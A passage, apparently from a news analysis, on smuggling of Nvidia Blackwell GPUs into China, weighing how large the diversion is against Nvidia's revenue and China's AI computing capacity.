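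The newest hardware should be harder to smuggle, since a cabinet of 72 Blackwell GPUs weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling. The Gigabyte system in Shanghai shows that someone got 72 of these GPUs there anyway. Smugglers can also avoid the problem by buying ordinary eight-GPU servers, which can hold B200s.

Whether the diversion is "large-scale" depends on the comparison. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is equivalent to less than 5% of Nvidia's revenue, so the company could lose all of this business and still grow quickly. But the smuggled chips may have provided a third of China's computing power for AI.
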